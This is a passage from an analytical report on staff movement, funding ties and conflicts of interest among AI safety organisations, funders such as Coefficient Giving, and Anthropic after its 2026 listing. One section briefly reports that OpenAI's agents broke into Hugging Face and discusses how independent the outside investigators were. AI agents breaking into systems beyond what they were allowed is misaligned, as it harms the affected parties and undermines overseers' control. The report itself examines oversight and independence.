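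Some people move between government and effective altruist organisations. Matt Putz was a grantmaker at Coefficient, then worked at the European Commission's AI Office, which helps to enforce the European Union's AI law, and then became a visiting scholar, according to Forethought's *Matt Putz*. Geoffrey Irving left the UK AI Security Institute to found Resolution with funding from Coefficient. Tom Rowlands did communications for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours as a student, then spent eight years at Britain's Foreign Office, a much larger institution. He returned to effective altruist organisations, spending a year helping them find senior staff, and joined Coefficient in October 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Tom Rowlands*.

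Some staff come from outside the network. Rosie Campbell, CHAI's first assistant director, arrived in 2017 from the BBC's research department, according to Timelines. Naina Bajekal, who became director of communications at Open Philanthropy in July 2024, had spent a decade in journalism and was an executive editor at TIME. Both jobs needed skills that other professions teach. Outsiders may find it harder to get jobs that require a long record of thinking about AI risk, since few of them have one.

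### Counting earlier posts at Forethought

Individual cases can make a pattern look stronger than it is, so the count below covers a whole staff. I chose Forethought because it is small and publishes biographies. The count is original to this report and uses the fourteen people on the staff list stored on 22 November 2026.

The coding rule counts anyone who previously had a job, founding role or regular contract at another research centre, grantmaker or movement organisation concerned with effective altruism or catastrophic risk. It excludes AI companies, governments, ordinary university posts and short fellowships. Where Forethought's own biography of a person was unavailable, a former employer's page can count as evidence if it names the person's post.

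Ten people meet the rule. Three previously worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a very large scale. According to Forethought's *Mia Taylor*, *Amrit Sidhu-Brar* and *Stefan Torges*, Taylor was the center's interim research director, Sidhu-Brar was its director of operations, and Torges launched its fellowship programme. Dalton, McCurdy and MacAskill had senior roles at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and MacAskill lists himself on his site as its co-founder and president.

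Rose Hadshar is a less obvious case. According to Forethought's *Rose Hadshar*, she was a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute and later did AI governance research under contract for Open Philanthropy and another organisation. Her job at the institute is enough to count her even if contract work is excluded.

The count leaves out the other four. Forethought's *James Tillman* mentions only software engineering and a philosophy degree, and its *Lexi Scholefield* names no earlier job. Bridge would count if the rule included fellowships. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, but AI Impacts' *Articles by Zach Stein-Perlman* lists articles and does not say whether he had a job there.

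| Person | Earlier body in the network | Counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Davidson | Open Philanthropy | Yes | Forethought |
| William MacAskill | Centre for Effective Altruism and others | Yes | Forethought |
| Mia Taylor | Center on Long-Term Risk | Yes | Forethought |
| Linch Zhang | Rethink Priorities | Yes | Forethought |
| Hazel Browne | Coefficient Giving | Yes | Forethought |
| Rose Hadshar | Future of Humanity Institute | Yes | Forethought |
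| Max Dalton | Centre for Effective Altruism | Yes | Forethought |
| Stefan Torges | Center on Long-Term Risk, Macroscopic Ventures | Yes | Forethought |
| Amrit Sidhu-Brar | Center on Long-Term Risk | Yes | Forethought |
| Jessica McCurdy | Centre for Effective Altruism | Yes | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| John Bridge | Fellowship only | No | Forethought |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | Unclear | No | AI Impacts |
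| James Tillman | None named | No | Forethought |
| Lexi Scholefield | None named | No | Forethought |

Ten out of fourteen is 71 per cent. The figure would be 64 per cent using only Forethought's own biographies, and 86 per cent if both Bridge and Stein-Perlman should also be counted. Someone whose biography lists no earlier post may still have had one.

Forethought more or less planned this result. At its launch, it said it wanted to hire from among "the handful of people" with the best records on hard questions about AI futures, and it named the Future of Humanity Institute and a research team at Open Philanthropy as its models. Most people with such records built them at places like those. The percentage therefore can't be applied to CHAI, where a professor may recruit doctoral students from anywhere in computer science.

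The count shows a cluster within the field more than a single closed network, since none of the fourteen biographies mentions CHAI or CAIS. Forethought's staff mostly come from movement organisations, funders and bodies that study the long-term future, while CHAI and CAIS grew out of machine learning at Berkeley.

Three of the fourteen have also helped decide grants. Browne did so at Coefficient, and Torges oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants at Macroscopic Ventures. Linch Zhang is a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund alongside his work at Forethought, according to Forethought's *Linch Zhang*, though that page still calls him a visiting scholar and may be out of date. Forethought therefore knows how funders think, which must help when it raises money, whereas a rival group started by outsiders would have to learn this.

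### Three tests for a revolving door

A revolving door is the movement of staff between two bodies when one holds power over the other. The term usually describes officials who regulate an industry and then take jobs in it. Three tests help separate such moves from ordinary job changes.

1. **Power.** Could one employer pay, regulate or overrule the other around the time of the move?
2. **Timing.** How long was the gap between the two jobs?
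3. **Direction.** Did the person leave the body with power or join it?

The person's power matters most, because someone with little power has little to abuse. Timing matters because loyalties and hopes of a job fade. The risk also depends on the direction of the move. A grantmaker who leaves for a recipient may have been generous to it beforehand, and former colleagues at the funder may stay generous to it out of friendship. Someone who leaves a recipient for a funder may favour old colleagues, or may know their weaknesses better than anyone else on the team.

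| Person | Move | Power | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Dalton | Centre for Effective Altruism to Forethought | None known | Not stated | Neither |
| Tom Davidson | Open Philanthropy to Forethought | No known grant | Probably one job between | Left a funder |
| Hazel Browne | Coefficient to Forethought | No known grant, but a link through the chair | Not stated | Left a funder |
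| Max Daniel | Forethought Foundation to Open Philanthropy | Yes, a grant in 2023 | Not stated | Joined the funder |
| Zach Robinson | Open Philanthropy to Effective Ventures | Yes, a funder of the movement | Not stated | Left the funder |
| Geoffrey Irving | UK AI Security Institute to Resolution | None over Resolution, which was new | Short | Left government |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI to Anthropic | None known | Not stated | Neither |

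Calling these moves a revolving door would be unfair, because most of them fail the first test. Dalton's former employer had no known power over Forethought. Coefficient has made no known grant to Forethought, though Forethought's donors are unnamed.

Coefficient is also connected to Forethought through Max Daniel, Forethought's chair, who is the funder's chief of staff and previously worked at the Forethought Foundation, according to Forethought's *Max Daniel*. The page uses the funder's former name, Open Philanthropy, so it may be out of date. If it is current, a senior employee of the field's largest funder heads the board of a research group that has hired at least two of the funder's former staff. A strict count of interlocks would exclude this connection because Daniel does not govern Coefficient.

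Daniel's own career meets both the power and direction tests, since he worked for the Forethought Foundation and then for Open Philanthropy, which funded it. The dates of these jobs are missing. The connection would be weak if he had left the foundation years before the April 2023 grant, and if he had only just joined Open Philanthropy, a careful funder would have kept him out of the decision. Nothing suggests that he took part in it.

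Robinson's move is the clearest case of someone leaving a funder to run a body that depends on the same sort of money. It also has an innocent explanation, since Effective Ventures needed an experienced manager during the FTX crisis. The tests only identify moves that call for a closer look and can't establish whether anyone behaved badly.

Irving's case shows that a private funder can gain influence by drawing researchers out of government, which the usual idea of a revolving door leaves out. The British institute had no power over Resolution, which did not exist until he and his colleagues founded it, so he could not have favoured it earlier. But the move took a group of public researchers out of an institute that made its own judgements, separately from Coefficient, and put them in an organisation that Coefficient alone funds. Coefficient did nothing improper by offering them money, and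 they may well get more done there, but the field now has one fewer team whose salaries come from elsewhere.

Some people work for a research centre and a funder at the same time. Stefan Torges ran operations for the Center on Long-Term Risk from late 2018 to mid-2023 and, for the last two of those years, also co-led the grantmaker Polaris Ventures (apparently an earlier name for Macroscopic Ventures), according to The Org's *Stefan Torges*. If Polaris considered grants to the Center in those two years, he had a conflict of interest and would have needed to withdraw from the decision. The Org compiles its profiles from other sources, so the dates may not be exact.

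### How a small academic field compares

Defenders of the network can fairly say that academic specialisms work in much the same way. A few hundred people who study one family of proteins, or one medieval language, review one another's papers, examine one another's students and hire from one another's departments. Someone who assesses grants this year may apply for one next year. The US National Science Foundation borrows many of its programme officers from universities, and they later return to institutions that apply to it for money. Scholars rarely find this scandalous, because nobody else could judge the work.

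The comparison explains most of the moves described here. Forethought would have been a worse research group if it had hired fourteen people with no earlier connection to its subject. A high count of earlier posts can't by itself establish a lack of independence, because the same count for a specialised university department would probably be higher.

AI safety still differs from a small academic specialism in two ways. Academics usually draw salaries from universities that teach many other subjects and don't much care which side they take in a specialist dispute, while many AI safety researchers work for non-profits that would have to close without grants. Academic funders also tend to have written rules that keep people away from applications by recent colleagues, and to use reviewers from many institutions. Coefficient now usually needs only one approval besides the investigator's to make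 a grant, so it matters a good deal whether either person used to work for the applicant or would like to.

Funders could narrow the gap without stopping people from changing jobs. They could publish which staff withdrew from a decision, and ask for an outside opinion on any applicant that recently employed one of their grantmakers. They could also require departing grantmakers to stay out of their new employer's applications for a year or two. A long ban on moving would do more harm, since it would keep experienced people out of the few jobs that need them.

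### Fellows in Washington

The most public dispute over career paths has concerned fellows in government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays technology specialists to work in Washington. Some of its fellows were in congressional offices and federal agencies working on AI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias. They also worried about support for licensing rules that could protect the leading AI companies from smaller rivals.

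Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda to promote and that the fellows answered to the offices that hosted them. This is reasonable as far as formal authority goes, because a senator can ignore or dismiss a fellow, and Open Philanthropy can do neither. The model is not unusual either. American scientific societies have sponsored fellows in Congress since 1973, largely because congressional offices can't afford many technical experts. Horizon has placed more groups of fellows since its reply.

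The critics were still right that the source of the fellows matters. Dozens of societies from different disciplines sponsor the older fellowships, so it is hard for any one society to shape the advice Congress receives. When one funder with a strong view of AI risk pays for a large share of the available AI specialists, an office may hear that view more often even if no one tells fellows to promote it. Fellows who hope to work later for a body with the same funder also have a mild reason not to offend the funder.

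Horizon's fellows do not fit the revolving-door tests neatly, since they work in a public office while a private body pays them. There is no gap between the public work and the private pay, and Congress has power over the companies the fellows advise on, but Open Philanthropy was not one of those companies. The closest comparison is a donor who pays for an expert witness. The expert may be honest and correct, but a court would still want to know who was paying and to hear from someone else.

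Ending the fellowship would not remove the network from Washington. If McCurdy is right about the alumni of her student group, people with the same background already influence AI policy from ordinary jobs, where nobody has to disclose a sponsor. A better test of influence would compare offices that hosted fellows with similar offices that applied for a fellow but did not get one. If both groups later sponsored similar bills, the critics' fear would look exaggerated.

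## Conflicts of interest and shares in AI companies

A grantmaker might favour an applicant because the two share an employer, are close friends, live in the same house or own shares in the same company. Open Philanthropy wrote rules for such cases, and Coefficient Giving has kept most of them. The rules work reasonably well when a grantmaker's friend applies for money, but they don't cover donors who grow richer as AI companies do. That gap has mattered more since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, when the gifts its founders had promised were worth $112 billion.

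### Conflict and bias

A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could bias a judgement that others rely on. That interest may be money, friendship, love or the hope of a job. A grantmaker who assesses her brother's charity has a conflict even if she reaches the right decision. Bias can also arise without a conflict, for example if a grantmaker is charmed by an applicant she has no ties to.

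Organisations make rules about conflicts of interest because bias is hard to detect. People often don't notice their own bias, and colleagues can only guess at it. But people can declare a marriage or a shareholding, and others can check it.

A conflict is actual if the private interest bears on a decision the person is making now, as when a grantmaker assesses an application from her husband's laboratory. It is potential if the interest could bear on a later decision, as when the laboratory might apply next year. It is apparent, or "perceived", if outsiders could reasonably suspect a private interest, whether or not there is one. A grantmaker who sold her shares in a company last month may no longer have anything to gain, but people who don't know about the sale could still reasonably suspect that she does.

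None of this implies misconduct. Case Western Reserve University (2026) tells its staff that conflicts are routine in university life and that most are manageable. Organisations can have conflicts too. Tufts University's *Conflict of Interest Policy* has separate rules for cases where the university's own financial relationships might compromise its objectivity. A university that owns part of a drug company has a conflict when its hospital tests the company's drug, even if none of the hospital's doctors own shares.

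### Coefficient's rules for its staff

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a public summary of the internal rules for its staff. Anyone who investigates or recommends grants must keep a list of private ties that might overlap with their work, and update it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, people they have mentored and anyone who supports them financially.

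Coefficient's lawyers read these lists, consult the organisation's leaders and recommend what to do about each tie. Sometimes the investigator only has to tell the colleagues who will approve the grant. In other cases an independent reviewer assesses it, or the investigator withdraws. The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, how unfair the decision might look and whether a suitable replacement is available.

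The last condition is practical, but it weakens the rule where ties are closest. If only two people at Coefficient understand a line of research and both are friends of the applicant, their withdrawal would leave nobody competent to judge the grant. One of them would probably investigate the grant and declare the friendship to an approver who knows less about the subject.

Staff should also normally refuse gifts from grantees, and must declare any worth more than $50 that they can't politely decline. They need permission before accepting outside pay. They may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, or trade on confidential information.

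Coefficient Giving also discourages its staff from joining the boards of grantees or likely grantees, and suggests that they attend as observers instead. The summary that Open Philanthropy had online in August 2025 did not include this advice, but it gave more examples, including a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. The two versions are otherwise much the same.

The public rules have several gaps:

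- Investigators declare their ties to colleagues, but Coefficient does not promise to tell the public about them.
- The list of ties includes past employers but not the employers an investigator hopes to join, unless they fall under a general heading for other interests.
- The lawyers consult the organisation's leaders, and the summary does not explain who decides when a leader has the conflict.
- The rules cover "team members". They do not mention shares owned by the donors, or by Coefficient as an organisation.

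The internal policy may fill some of these gaps, but outsiders can judge the rules only by applying them to known cases.

### The OpenAI grant of 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, paid at $10 million a year for three years. This was more than five times the size of CHAI's launch grant. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says that Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

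The page ends with two sentences of "relationship disclosures". The OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties were actual conflicts of interest by any ordinary definition. The head of the funder lived with two employees of the recipient, OpenAI, and was about to marry a relative of one of them. As a non-profit, OpenAI had no shares for any of them to own, but the grant helped fund his housemates' employer.

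The advisers' position is harder to defend than the engagement. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable organisations "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and that it had consulted its advisers again about the grant. Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had others and may have kept these two out of the discussion, but the page doesn't state whether it did, or whether Karnofsky withdrew from the decision.

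Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant did not depend on anyone's private life. It thought the organisations building the most advanced AI would strongly influence whether safety research became respectable, and it wanted to be close to one of them. It also thought OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks if very powerful AI arrived within about twenty years. OpenAI had other large donors, so Open Philanthropy would not be supplying an uncomfortable share of its income. Open Philanthropy also expected that working closely with OpenAI would teach it about the field and help it respond to unpredictable events.

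Much of this has held up well. OpenAI became one of the most important companies in the world within a few years, and a funder that saw this coming in 2017 deserves credit. An informal friendship with OpenAI's staff may even have helped Open Philanthropy see it. Open Philanthropy also recorded its disagreement with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, which might make misuse easier.

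The grant may have been unwise even if its funder was right about OpenAI's importance. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early criticism, Hoffman described the money as the price of a board seat. He thought that OpenAI and DeepMind were probably not working on the problems most relevant to AI far more capable than people. By presenting their ordinary research as a route to safety, they would draw attention and money away from groups such as MIRI and FHI. If he was right, the grant meant that a safety funder was endorsing an organisation that was making the problem worse. OpenAI's later success makes this criticism more serious, because a mistaken endorsement could do more harm as OpenAI became more important.

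Open Philanthropy's $30 million probably changed little. According to one contributor to the EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had not been desperate to sell a board seat; Open Philanthropy was welcome to join, but he was fine if it didn't want to. This account weakens the charge that the money made OpenAI's rise possible, and raises the question of whether Open Philanthropy could have had the same seat for less.

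The case for the grant therefore depends on what Karnofsky achieved on the board. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Another contributor to the same discussion pointed out that it is hard to show that one board member changed anything, and that people might be unable, for legal reasons, to describe what had happened.

Open Philanthropy's argument for the grant relied on several judgements that friendship could easily have influenced. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us" and counted existing informal relationships as a reason to expect good communication. People usually think well of the values of those they choose to live with. Someone with no ties to OpenAI might still have recommended the same grant. One reason to choose OpenAI over DeepMind was that DeepMind belonged to Google and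 had little need of a grant.

Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for publishing the ties, since few funders would have publicly disclosed who lived with whom. But OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication, which makes it less useful as a candid assessment. Disclosure also only lets readers discount a decision after the funder has made it. An outside reviewer with no friends at OpenAI could have tested the argument beforehand. Open Philanthropy could also have sent someone other than Karnofsky to the board, an option it would at least have had to consider under Coefficient's present advice against joining grantees' boards.

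### Karnofsky's move to Anthropic

Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei have since married. She and her brother founded Anthropic with five colleagues, and she is now its president. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), Karnofsky also works there and led the development of its latest Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic will handle the risks of its models.

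The harder problem came earlier, when Anthropic already existed and Karnofsky was still at Open Philanthropy. Recusal would have been as awkward for him as it was for Effective Ventures' trustees after FTX collapsed, because almost every grant for AI policy, model testing or public advocacy could affect an AI company's costs or reputation. He could hardly have worked on AI if he had withdrawn from all of these grants, but withdrawing only from grants to Anthropic would have left most of the ways his decisions could affect his wife's company unaddressed.

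Karnofsky's situation fits Open Philanthropy's general definition of a conflict of interest, because he had a private interest that bore on his official work, although the organisation's later example, a spouse who is an executive at a grantee, does not cover it. A realistic remedy would have been to give someone else the final say on grants that could clearly help or hurt AI companies. Whether Open Philanthropy did this is not public.

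Karnofsky's present position is simpler in one respect, because his job at Anthropic is public knowledge and nobody now relies on him to decide how Open Philanthropy spends its money. But outsiders do rely on Anthropic's safety policy, and he led its revision while being paid by the company and married to one of its largest individual shareholders. He has argued for measures that help "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Transformer reports that critics see this as motivated reasoning, meaning that people find arguments for what suits them.

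Karnofsky's record is of only limited help in judging that charge. He favoured working closely with AI developers in 2017, well before Anthropic existed, so his job there can't be the source of that view. But he was already living with two OpenAI researchers by then, so he had personal ties to the industry even at that time. His arguments have to be judged on their merits, and people without his ties are better placed to do that.

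### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In November 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million, according to Forbes India. He and Cari Tuna had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early in 2025. Tuna said this would let them put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple own no part of OpenAI.

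The transfer removed the most obvious problem, because Moskovitz no longer profits personally if Anthropic's shares rise. But it came about four years after the investment. During that time, the main donor to AI safety owned part of a company whose conduct his grantees studied and whose regulation some of them tried to influence.

The transfer may not have removed the conflict entirely. If Anthropic does well, the vehicle has more money for causes the couple care about. That is an institutional conflict, like a university's when it owns shares in a drug company. Most people would find it less worrying than a chance of private profit, but a philanthropist who believes his grants save lives may want money for them as much as an investor wants personal profit.

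Moskovitz and Good Ventures together had about $21 billion to give away in late 2025, and their $500 million stake in Anthropic was only around 2.4 per cent of that. If a damaging report had cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, they would have lost $50 million, too little to change their plans. The stake has probably grown a good deal since then. The founders' shares roughly tripled in value between February and November 2026, and a $500 million stake that did the same would now be worth about $1.5 billion.

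Moskovitz may have a larger financial interest in AI through his Facebook fortune, since Facebook's parent company, Meta, is a large AI developer. If much of his or the foundation's wealth is still in Meta shares, moving the Anthropic stake did not reduce that exposure.

### Anthropic's listing and its founders' pledge

Moskovitz's stake is small compared with the fortunes of Anthropic's seven founders, who have all promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The company sold shares to the public at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for a listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting staff options. The first trade was at $111.50, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI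 safety after record IPO*.

The value of the pledge has risen with each new price for the company. Sataua and Canelakes of Fortune magazine valued it in October and November, and Transformer made the earlier estimate. The last figure in the table is the value of the same shares at the opening price.

| Date in 2026 | Price used | Value of the founders' pledge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Company valued at $380 billion | About $38 billion | Transformer |
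| October | Latest private share price | Nearly $80 billion | Sataua |
| 18 November | Offer price of $83 | $112 billion | Canelakes |
| 19 November | Opening price of $111.50 | About $150 billion | Calculated |

Anthropic's founders have not yet given the money they pledged. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the company's filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, adds that Anthropic will match employees' gifts by up to three to one, and that the value of all this giving depends on the share price.

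The company also plans to set aside 5 per cent of its shares for an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). At the offer price, that stake would be worth about $75 billion if the share total includes staff options, or $55 billion if it doesn't. Either sum is several times what Good Ventures holds.

Most of this money will not arrive soon. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, and the founders up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Charities can therefore expect larger gifts from staff no earlier than spring 2027, and possibly much later from the founders.

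### Who loses if the shares fall

After giving away the 80 per cent they pledged, the founders would still have a large financial interest in the share price, and so a conflict of interest. At the offer price, their shares were worth $140 billion in total, or an average of $20 billion per founder, so each would keep about $4 billion on average.

The pledge also gives charities an interest in Anthropic's share price. If an investigation found a serious fault in one of the company's models and the shares fell by a tenth, the founders' holdings would lose $14 billion. Of that, $2.8 billion would have stayed with the founders and $11.2 billion would have gone to charity, so the future recipients as a group would lose four times as much as the founders.

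The risk of a conflict of interest depends largely on which charities receive the money. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work helped to inspire effective altruism, hopes that AI donors will concentrate on extreme poverty and farm animals. He told the Associated Press that he does not see AI safety as the larger part of the movement (*Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, 2026). A charity that hands out bed nets can accept Anthropic shares with little worry, because it is not expected to judge whether Claude is safe. A group that tests AI models or campaigns for stricter laws has a real conflict if it hopes for the same money.

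Anthropic's new policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky himself noted on the forum LessWrong that many Anthropic employees socialise within the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares would meet the policy's requirement even if it expected half of next year's budget from Anthropic shareholders.

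Reviewers could close this gap by refusing gifts from a company's staff for some years before and after reviewing the company. They would then need other funding, which is hard to find in a field with so few large funders. A cap on such gifts would be easier to follow, though less reassuring.

Transformer gives several reasons to expect effective altruist causes to receive a good part of the money. Dario Amodei and at least two colleagues have publicly pledged to give at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. These figures don't show how any individual will give, and the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement.

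A contributor to the EA Forum predicted that donors in the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Their money would then go mostly to safety work that companies are comfortable with, such as technical research, and not to groups that want to stop those companies. Anthropic employees who think their company makes AI safer could also make this choice in good faith, because they would see little sense in funding a campaign to shut it down even if they owned no shares. An observer cannot tell sincere belief from self-interest when both lead to the same donation.

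Amy Schiller, an academic who has written a book about philanthropy, makes a more basic objection. Effective altruists have often argued that someone can do good by earning a lot of money and giving it away. Schiller told the Associated Press that this can support business practices that create the problems charities then try to solve. If Anthropic's products add to the danger from AI, gifts to AI safety would partly repair damage done in earning the money. The objection is much weaker if Anthropic makes the industry safer than it would otherwise be, as its founders believe.

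On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that AI systems are safe, and not to bend to "business or political pressure". He may well mean this, but the promise gives outsiders no way to check his decisions, and public shareholders now have a reason to object to delay.

### Shares for malaria nets

Coefficient sometimes invests in companies as well as making grants, because businesses do some of the important safety and biosecurity work. In October 2026 it announced that it would donate any shares it received through these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the purpose is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent.

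The Against Malaria Foundation is a good choice of recipient because it has no part in assessing AI companies. If Coefficient had promised the shares to AI safety groups, it would have passed its conflict of interest on to the people whose judgement matters most. The gift is also immediate, so Coefficient won't hold the shares while waiting for a better price.

The arrangement leaves some of the conflict in place. It applies "by default", so Coefficient can presumably make exceptions. It covers shares that Coefficient receives from now on, so it probably excludes the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz bought in 2021. Coefficient could also benefit indirectly, because it has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. If the donated shares became very valuable, Coefficient could give the foundation less of its other money and spend the difference elsewhere. This may not happen, because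 the foundation could absorb a large gift and still need Coefficient's support. It estimates that it could use $4 billion to $5 billion in new funding over six years.

Coefficient has a more lasting interest, unrelated to shares, in advising new donors, and newly rich AI employees are among the most promising. TNW reported in September 2026 that Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. He compared this to the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Coefficient hopes to guide some of that money, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who own it.

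On 30 November 2026, Coefficient and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion to charities that GiveWell recommends. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) explains that they are spending faster because they expect much more funding from Good Ventures and other donors in the coming years. He does not attribute this growth to AI alone, but if AI shares collapsed, some of the donors whom Coefficient expects to continue this work might never appear.

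Some recipients compare this prospect with the grants that FTX promised. The comparison is fair in that recipients are again planning around money that has not yet arrived, but Anthropic sells a real product and its staff earned their shares legitimately. Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity group SecureBio told Transformer that even if the company later failed, no court would make charities return what they had already received.

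### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face investigation

TNW reported that OpenAI asked two outside groups to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and that one of them, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. TNW concluded that independent scrutiny of advanced AI was coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny.

That conclusion goes too far for this investigation. A funder's investments can bias a grantee's findings only if the findings could affect their value, the funder could reward or punish the grantee, and the grantee has some idea of what the funder would like to hear. Coefficient has power over Redwood because it can decline to renew the grant, but it is hard to see which result its donors would have preferred.

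Moskovitz and Tuna have no shares in OpenAI, and their non-profit vehicle held shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. A harsh report might have helped Anthropic by sending it customers, or hurt it by frightening investors away from AI companies or encouraging stricter laws. Someone at Redwood who wanted to please the donors would not have known whether a harsh report would do so. The grant was also a fixed sum, so Redwood would not have lost any of it if AI shares fell.

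OpenAI's role threatened the investigators' independence more directly. OpenAI chose them, and they needed its cooperation to find out what the agents had done. A group that hopes for similar work in future has a reason to be tactful, whoever pays its salaries. Redwood's grant from Coefficient may even have helped, because a group with $36 million from elsewhere is freer to criticise OpenAI.

The answer would be different if Redwood investigated Anthropic. A harsh report could reduce the value of the donors' vehicle and lose Redwood future gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff. Redwood's present funder and possible future donors would all have an interest in a lenient report. Redwood might still write an honest one, but it would be worth having a second investigator who takes no money from either source.

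### What readers can learn from a disclosure

Journalists who cover the field face a similar problem. Transformer, an AI news outlet, discloses in its article on Anthropic's donors that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that Longview Philanthropy and Kaufman have given money to its publisher, Tarbell.

The same article repeats a public claim by Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, that Coefficient refused to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her claim is weak evidence on its own, because Coefficient rejects many applicants and may have thought her campaign would not work. But a timid outlet could easily have left the accusation out, so publishing it counts in Transformer's favour, though one article can't show whether its editors avoided other stories.

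Like most grantees, Transformer discloses only the name of its funder. Readers would not see the conflict in a story about Anthropic unless they also knew that the funder's main donors had put Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle. Grantees that write about AI companies could add a sentence about such holdings whenever they are relevant, and Coefficient could make this easy by publishing an up-to-date list.

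## What independent judgement means and how ties reduce it

A reviewer may own no shares in an AI company, hold no board seats and take no money from the funder of the people she reviews, yet still make the same mistakes as they do because she learned the subject from the same teachers. Rules about money and board seats can't prevent that. Shared mistakes matter most when many people in the field agree, because readers naturally treat twenty signatures as much stronger evidence than three, which is right only if the signatories don't tend to make the same mistakes.

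### Three kinds of independence

An organisation is financially independent if it could lose any one funder and carry on much as before. It is organisationally independent if nobody outside it can overrule its decisions. People's judgements are independent of each other if one person's error does not predict another's.

An organisation can be financially independent without being independent in its governance or its thinking. A hypothetical project inside Effective Ventures, funded by small gifts from thousands of people, could have survived the loss of any donor. But the charity's trustees could still have overruled it, and its staff might have taken all their views on AI from the same few blogs as their colleagues on other projects.

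CAIS appears to have been organisationally independent of Open Philanthropy in 2023, since the two had no known interlock, but it relied on Open Philanthropy for most of its income. Its researchers would also have lacked independence of judgement if they had adopted their funder's estimates of the danger from AI. Nothing suggests that they did, and Dan Hendrycks has complained about that kind of deference.

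Two people can make independent judgements even if they depend on the same employer. For example, two chemists in one company's laboratory might test separate samples of a liquid for poison, using different instruments and without comparing notes. The same manager can dismiss both and the same account pays them, but a fault in one instrument is no evidence of a fault in the other.

The exact definition needs a little notation. Let T be the true answer to a question, and let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second person get it wrong. Their judgements are independent if

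P(E₁ | E₂, T) = P(E₁ | T)

Two people judge independently if, once you know the truth, learning that one was wrong does not change the chance that the other was wrong. In a larger group, this must hold for each member, whatever you learn about the others' errors.

The condition "given the truth" is needed because good judges often agree. Two competent doctors usually give the same diagnosis because both are usually right. Their diagnoses are therefore correlated, even if an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely.

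Votes can be statistically dependent even when no voter affects another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Two jurors who never speak will both go wrong if they believe the same lying witness. Shared concepts, methods and hypotheses can have the same effect, so intellectual ties may matter more here than financial ones.

### The effective number of judgements

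Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. Each estimate equals the truth plus an error. The errors average zero and have the same variance, σ², which measures how far the estimates typically stray from the truth. Any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

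variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If m experts were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judgements:

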